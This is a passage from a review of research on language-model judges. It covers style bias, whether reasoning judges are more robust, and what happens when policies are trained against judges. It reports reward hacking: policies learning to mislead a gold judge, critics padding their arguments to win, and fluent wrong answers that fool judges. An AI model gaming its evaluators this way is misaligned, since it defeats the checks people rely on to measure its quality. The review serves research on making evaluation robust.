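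Naming the criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) made the judges more biased, even though the conciseness criterion should have counted against padding. This result is weak evidence about long reasoning, because the printed prompt still specifies a verdict followed by two to four sentences.

The evidence-first prompt resembles commit-first judging. The judge writes notes with supporting quotations, can't change them afterwards, and scores the summaries from the notes alone. With this prompt, the judge called 82% to 94% of the unaltered pairs ties, which may explain part of its stability. But the criteria prompt also produced many ties (71% to 84%), and its verdicts still shifted. The study doesn't test formatting or report confidence intervals. Because neither summary in a pair was better to begin with, the study also can't show whether padding would outweigh an error.

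### Invoking accuracy and being accurate

The sickle-cell example from Chen and colleagues shows why a stated criterion is weak evidence of what decided a verdict. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and rated the longer answer, which explains seven symptoms, above one that only lists symptoms. Its written objection to the list was that two items, vision loss and painful red or yellow skin lesions, are not typical of the disease.

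The objection to the skin lesions is reasonable, but sickle-shaped cells can damage sight by blocking small blood vessels in the retina. RM-R1's wording also becomes stronger, from calling the items "not typical", which is defensible for a complication that many patients never develop, to calling them inaccuracies.

RM-R1 is also less strict with the answer it prefers. That answer omits jaundice and swollen hands and feet, two classic signs that the list includes. RM-R1 also doesn't flag the answer's claim that the disease causes dark patches on the hands and feet, which are not a usual symptom.

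RM-R1 therefore named the right criterion but applied it badly. The 40% weight didn't enter any calculation, since the judgement contains no scores to multiply by it. An experimenter could test whether length decided the verdict by cutting the longer answer to seven bare items, or adding explanations to the list, and running the judge again.

Even when a judge scores each criterion, its overall verdict may not follow from those scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a regression that predicts a judge's overall verdicts from its scores on each criterion. An R² of 1 would mean the scores fully account for the verdicts. The paper cites previously reported values ranging from 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.10 for a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1. It treats the unexplained part as implicit bias, but random variation would also lower R².

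Judges also reach correct verdicts for poor reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that this happens often when judges compare answers but very rarely when models solve mathematics problems. A judge choosing between two answers can guess correctly half the time, far more often than a faulty derivation produces the right number.

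One remedy is to reward the reasons as well as the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the two rewards, so a correct verdict receives little reward if its reasons don't match those a human gave. Such training should produce better critiques, but a judge could still learn to write reasons that match the human's while basing its verdicts on response length.

### Whether the full reasoning reveals more

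Reasoning judges write their reasoning before the verdict, so it may reveal more about what decided the verdict than a short explanation written afterwards. The available evidence comes from tasks other than judging answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave models hints and checked whether they acknowledged them. By an approximate keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers.

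Models that wrote longer reasoning did not consistently score higher on the study's main measure of acknowledgement. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 951 tokens and scored 84.9%, while OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote 3,818 tokens and scored 56.9%.

A model's reasoning can also leave out a style cue that affected its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested seven models on three decision tasks, including hiring, and looked for features that changed decisions but weren't mentioned in the reasoning. One feature it found was the formality of the writing.

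Still, a model's reasoning can affect its decision, even though it may not record everything else that influenced it. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions about social groups. Bias in the reasoning was only moderately correlated with bias in the answers, with most correlations below 0.6. But when the researchers inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers.

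### Phrases that imitate second thoughts

Reasoning models often write a first attempt, then something like "wait", then a correction. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that a judge might therefore treat the second of two answers as a correction of the first. They inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers and found that it made DeepSeek's models more likely to choose the second. They named this superficial reflection bias.

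DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, reacted in a similar way. Even without the phrase, it favoured the second answer more than DeepSeek-R1 did. The table shows accuracy on one set of preference pairs, depending on where the better answer appeared:

| Judge | Reasoning | Better answer first | Better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 39 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 60 | 85 |
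| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 90 | 65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 61 | 72 |

In both families, answer order affects the reasoning model less. DeepSeek-R1 also has a smaller order effect than V3 on the other three sets of preference pairs. The original Llama strongly favours the first answer, while the distilled Llama slightly favours the second, so training on R1's output may have changed the direction of the preference as well as its size.

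Zhou and colleagues tested the same phrase in JudgeBiasBench, always placing the better answer first. The table gives bias sensitivity rates for the phrase and for a separate test that moved the better answer from first place to second.

| Judge | Phrase inserted | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1 | 45.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 8.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 7.9 |
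| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.7 | 30.0 |

The most affected judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is not a reasoning model. The rates for o4-mini, Kimi-K2-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude are too close to rank, since each has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Qwen3-8B's low rate may be misleading because the model strongly prefers whichever answer comes first, and the better answer always came first in this test. This position bias could have hidden the effect of the phrase.

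The benchmark has no control with a neutral phrase, so some of these changes may not be caused by imitated reflection. Neither study gives good evidence that reasoning judges are more prone to this bias than other judges.

### What would count as a shift of bias

To show that reasoning shifts bias, an experimenter would need to run the same judge on the same pairs with and without reasoning, and find that one irrelevant feature loses influence while another gains it. Suppose that padding overturns 20% of correct verdicts without reasoning and 10% with it. If a confident tone overturns 5% without reasoning and 15% with it, the bias has shifted. If a confident tone overturns 5% in both cases, the bias has shrunk, at least for the features tested. The experimenter also needs to test a neutral edit to measure how many verdicts would change anyway. New vocabulary in the explanations, such as "accurate"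 in place of "comprehensive", doesn't show that the bias has shifted or shrunk.

The Qwen3-4B experiment by Jayarao and colleagues has nearly the right design, but the apparent rise in the effect of a named author was small enough to be noise. JudgeBiasBench compares different models, so its results can't settle the question.

Wang and colleagues compared models within the same family. They added a false claim that most people preferred the wrong answer, or that an expert endorsed it. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in points, over four datasets of each type:

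| Judge | Majority claim, preference pairs | Expert claim, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 27.8 | 19.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 loses less accuracy than V3 to both majority claims and expert claims, so its susceptibility to them appears to be reduced. The distilled Llama's susceptibility seems to have shifted instead, since it loses less to majority claims and more to expert claims. But its results are unstable, with accuracy on the unaltered mathematics questions at 37% in one test and 57% in the other. The effects of the two types of claim were also averaged over different kinds of question, and neither type is a matter of style.

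*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested language models for biases known from human psychology, though not in judging tasks, and found that reasoning models were no less biased than matched models without reasoning.

No result here meets the full standard for showing a shift in style bias. Several experiments show that particular style features lose influence, but the LatentRM comparison, for example, didn't test whether its models became more sensitive to a confident tone.

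## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

An experimenter testing for style bias can vary only the features they think of, such as length, headings or a confident tone. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common regardless of why they score well, so it can expose weaknesses in the judge that no benchmark covers.

### Why a fixed test can mislead

Suppose a reward model overrates a feature that appears in only 1 in 1,000 answers. About 1 in 500 test pairs contains it, so the flaw lowers benchmark accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But if each training step multiplies the odds of the feature by 1.05, half of the policy's answers will contain it after about 140 steps, and 99% after about 240.

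During training, a reward model scores only what the current policy writes, not the fixed set of answers used in a benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's answers differ substantially from the benchmark's. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to train worse policies. Accuracy on prompts from the training set was a much better predictor of policy quality.

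*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that have similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily in training with either judge, but the performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

A policy can also learn to exploit length, the most familiar style bias. In one experiment in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens while the reward model stayed fixed. Refitting the reward model to the policy's recent answers suppressed this growth. But correcting one bias may only lead the policy to exploit another, as the subtitle of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) suggests.

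### Reasoning judges as a source of reward

Researchers at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, let one strong model stand in for the true preference. This "gold" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The experiment had four steps:

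1. The gold judge scored answers to a wide range of user requests, giving about 164,000 training examples.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges (1.7B to 14B parameters) learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges (1.7B to 8B) first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning.
3. Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained with these judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, on requests that the judges had not trained on.
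4. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

In step 2, the reinforcement learning reward for a reasoning judge was

reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold score and ŝ is the judge's score. Missing by one point earns 0.988, missing by five earns 0.691, and an invalid score earns −1. This stage mainly fixed formatting errors, reducing malformed verdicts from 5–10% to under 1%.

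The table shows how closely several judges agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples, and what happened when policies trained with them. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training policies with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | reward hacking |
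| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | high gold scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | high gold scores |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 8B, low reasoning effort | 79.9 | reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning effort | 86.0 | better than low effort, worse than high |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge was a poor predictor of how well training against it worked. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge most closely, yet the policies trained against it still hacked it. Policies trained against the 4B reasoning judge earned high scores from the gold judge, even though that judge agreed with the gold judge less than either 14B judge did.

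Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. With a larger judge, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point when training with the 14B judge, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested prevented the reward hacking.

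With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (The 1.7B reasoning judge was less successful. Its policies peaked higher than those of the 1.7B non-reasoning judge, but they still declined.)

#### How the policies earned their high scores

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the gold scores had risen because the policies had learned to mislead the gold judge, not because the answers had become excellent. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge used the same strategy in all of the 100 or so outputs they inspected. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

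The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with a baseline model's in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The Llama policy scored 89.6 on the benchmark's creative writing questions, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4). The other two policies scored lower than the Llama policy.

Arena-Hard can adjust its scores for style, so readers can check how much of this success came from length and formatting. The table includes a second Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers.

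| Llama policy trained with | Questions | Without style adjustment | With style adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B judge, single scores | creative writing | 85.6 | 89.6 |
| 4B judge, single scores | hard prompts | 34.4 | 39.1 |
| 8B judge, comparisons | creative writing | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| 8B judge, comparisons | hard prompts | 97.2 | 86.2 |

The adjustment raised the first policy's scores. It lowered the second policy's scores by 8 and 11 points, but they remained close to o3's. Style therefore explains little of what these policies exploited, and correcting for it would not have exposed either one. RM-Bench, which varies only length and Markdown, would also have been unlikely to reveal the judges' weakness.

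#### What distillation, rubrics and effort contributed

Training a judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning (distillation) made much more difference to the policies trained against it than to its score on the static test. Without distillation, the 4B reasoning judge lost less than one point of agreement, but policies hacked it much as they hacked the non-reasoning judges. Rewarding only the verdict may be part of the problem. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, this made judges' reasons less consistent with human reasons, and rewarding the reasons as well raised consistency from 25% to 37%.

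Rubrics did not replace reasoning. When the gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, the untuned 14B judge's agreement rose from 41.7 to 60.9. The fine-tuned version gained only 1.9 points, and policies trained against it still hacked it.

Policies trained against judges that reasoned more got higher gold scores. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens of reasoning on average, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982. But an untuned Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring produced only limited improvement, so reasoning was not enough without training on the gold judge's labels.

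These results could mean that reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. But a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also have the same weaknesses. If so, an output that misleads one will mislead the other, and the gold score will keep rising. The misleading outputs suggest that this happened late in training. The slower gains before step 700 may have been real improvements, but the study doesn't establish this.

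### A contrary result in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking. Its gold judge was a Qwen3-32B model trained on Reddit votes on short stories, which gave its verdict without reasoning. The gold judge labelled story pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without. Each policy then wrote two stories per prompt and was trained with DPO to prefer the one that a smaller judge chose.

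The reasoning judges were more accurate on the static test at every size from 0.6B to 14B. But in seven of eight matched settings, training against the non-reasoning judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, a win rate of about 67%, though only five of the eight differences were clearly above zero. More training could also make a reasoning judge less useful. One checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

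The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed in the Meta and Yale study. In both studies, the more successful judges also worked like the gold judge. The gold judge in the Meta and Yale study reasoned, and it favoured policies trained with judges that had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge, which was trained on Reddit data, didn't reason and favoured policies trained with judges that didn't either.

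Raychev and colleagues say their gold judge may share preferences with the non-reasoning judges. When they used another model, Qwen3-235B, to compare the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the non-reasoning side in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. Policies could also get high gold ratings without varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge opened with the same line.

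### Scalar models and language-model judges on reasoning tasks

Problems with known answers avoid this difficulty because a policy's accuracy doesn't depend on what a judge prefers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, used such problems to compare scalar models with language-model judges. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B policy on 3,000 mathematics problems without showing the reward model the reference answers, and tested the policy on five mathematics competitions and a set of physics problems.

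| Reward model used in training | Kind | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene-RM-8B | scalar | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | scalar, for mathematics | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | generative | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | reasoning | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | reasoning | 41.3 | 16.4 |
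| Qwen3-32B | reasoning | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on this policy's answers | reasoning | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The Skywork model was the best publicly available reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, according to Aggarwal and colleagues, but training against it improved the policy's mathematics score by less than one point. Training against a reasoning judge about a fifth of its size, the same model as the starting policy, improved the score by 3.6 points. The reasoning judge's advantage probably comes from its ability to work through the mathematics, because the Llama judge also writes its verdict as text but did no better than the scalar models. In physics, the scalar Skywork model did slightly better than the two large reasoning judges that had no extra training.

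The last row shows the value of training a judge on the policy's own answers. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on answers from other models. These judges became more accurate on answers like those they had trained on, but policies trained against them scored 41.1 and 40.4 in mathematics, slightly less than the policy trained against the original Qwen3-32B.

The advantage of language-model judges was less clear in chat. Aggarwal and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 chat prompts and tested them on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with a baseline's. After adjustment for length, the policy trained with the Qwen3-1.7B judge won 43.9% of comparisons, against 43.0% for the policy trained with Skywork. The Qwen judge had compared every pair of answers during training. When it instead scored each answer separately, as a scalar model does, the policy trained with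 it won 40.1%.

The mathematics results show that reasoning judges can teach a policy to solve more problems, which matters more than a high score from another judge. They don't show whether style held the scalar models back, because the researchers did not measure the policies' style.

### Whether the judge or the capability gap sets the pace of hacking

When the answers are known, researchers can also measure how fast a policy learns to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked at 72.6% and begun to fall. Using an even weaker judge sped up the hacking.

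Adding a critic that argued against each answer raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and kept accuracy from declining. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer arguments, and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this.

Weakening the judge makes it less accurate and also puts it further behind the policy in capability, so the experiment by Kenton and colleagues can't show which of these speeds up hacking. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by pairing two small Qwen2.5 policies with judges of different sizes and families. The policies trained on grade-school mathematics, and the judges answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning or a reference answer.

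Wang measured a judge's initial ability by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random wrong one. The measure of hacking was

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers accepted at the start and F the share accepted later. If a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later, the fooled fraction is about 0.37. These are the results for the 0.5B policy with five of the judges:

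| Judge | AUC at start | Steps until fooled fraction reaches 0.5 | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 19 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 26 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 192 (estimate) | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 44 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 25 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |

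Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the final fooled fraction correlated with the judge's AUC at −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its correlation with the capability gap was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero.

How quickly the policy fools the judge is harder to explain. The 3B judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after 26 steps with the 0.5B policy, while the 7B judge took 90 steps with the 1.5B policy. If a larger gap between judge and policy protected the judge, the 3B judge should have lasted longer. This counts against the gap as an explanation, but Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two formally. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment barely tests the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues.

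Wang also trained both policies with correctness as the reward. This raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, whereas no judge produced a detectable improvement. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with the correct reward, so the judges alone can't explain its lack of progress.

The answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, every step was correct until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. As in the self-play study, such answers didn't have to be long. With the smallest judge, they averaged 186 tokens, against 183 for the other answers. We don't know whether reasoning would have slowed the hacking, but a judge that committed to its own answer first would have had a good chance of catching that addition error.

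### How far to trust a gold judge

Without known answers, researchers usually have to rely on a gold judge, which may have its own style bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly addresses this problem by measuring hacking by whether the training judge's and gold judge's scores drift apart over time. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't affect this measure.

The argument works only if the bias adds the same amount to every answer, but a preference for length adds more to longer answers. If a gold judge gave 0.1 extra points per 100 tokens, lengthening answers from 574 to 1,480 tokens would raise its score by 0.9 points without any improvement in substance. If the training judge had the same preference, both scores would rise together and the measure would show no hacking.

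*Judging the Judges* found that some judges prefer longer answers and others shorter ones, so the choice of gold judge could decide which policy looks better. Using several judges helps, but they can still miss the same flaws. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three strong judges from different families preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

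Human readers can notice problems that no score reveals, as they did in the Meta and Yale study. Blind human comparisons at several points in training would show whether the early gains were real and when the gold score stopped tracking quality. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% would be about 5 percentage points. Raters may also favour longer answers, so some comparisons should use answers of similar length, and someone should check the facts separately.

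Checking final answers automatically is more precise, but it only works for some tasks and doesn't assess the explanation. Another option is to give the training judge a known bias, as the testbed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does to study how biases trigger hacking. Comparing judges with and without reasoning in this testbed would directly test whether reasoning stops a policy from exploiting a particular style.

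### What a verdict costs during training

A scalar model generates no text, so it takes much less compute to run than the policy, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. Estimates of the overhead of writing a verdict vary widely. *RLBFF* (2025) puts reasoning judges at about 100 times slower than scalar models, while the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues reports an overhead of about five times for generative reward models in relatively controlled comparisons. The overhead depends heavily on how long the judge reasons. In the Meta and Yale study, the high-effort judge wrote 23 times as much as the low-effort one.

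Training multiplies the compute needed for judging because the judge has to score every answer the policy writes. The batch size that Liu, Yu and colleagues report implies at least 1,024 answers per step. At that size, 1,200 steps require about 1.2 million verdicts, or 1.2 billion tokens of reasoning at 982 tokens each. They used 32 A100 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. The reasoning judge therefore doubled the number of GPUs needed, and the total was roughly 7,700 GPU-hours per policy.

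*Think Twice* argues that modern training systems can spend less time waiting for a reasoning judge by scoring answers while the policy continues to train, but the judge still needs the same amount of computation.

Pairwise judging takes more computation. With eight answers to one prompt, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 verdicts, instead of 8 for scoring each answer separately. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried comparing every answer with one randomly chosen answer, which takes 14. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, the resulting policies scored 5.3 with separate scores, 6.3 with comparisons to one answer and 8.5 with all pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long, and decided against larger pairwise experiments.

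The computation required also limits how many judges researchers can try. *RLBFF* used scalar models to find the best training data, then trained a single reasoning judge on it. This saves a great deal of computation, but it assumes that the data that works best for a scalar model also works best for a reasoning judge.
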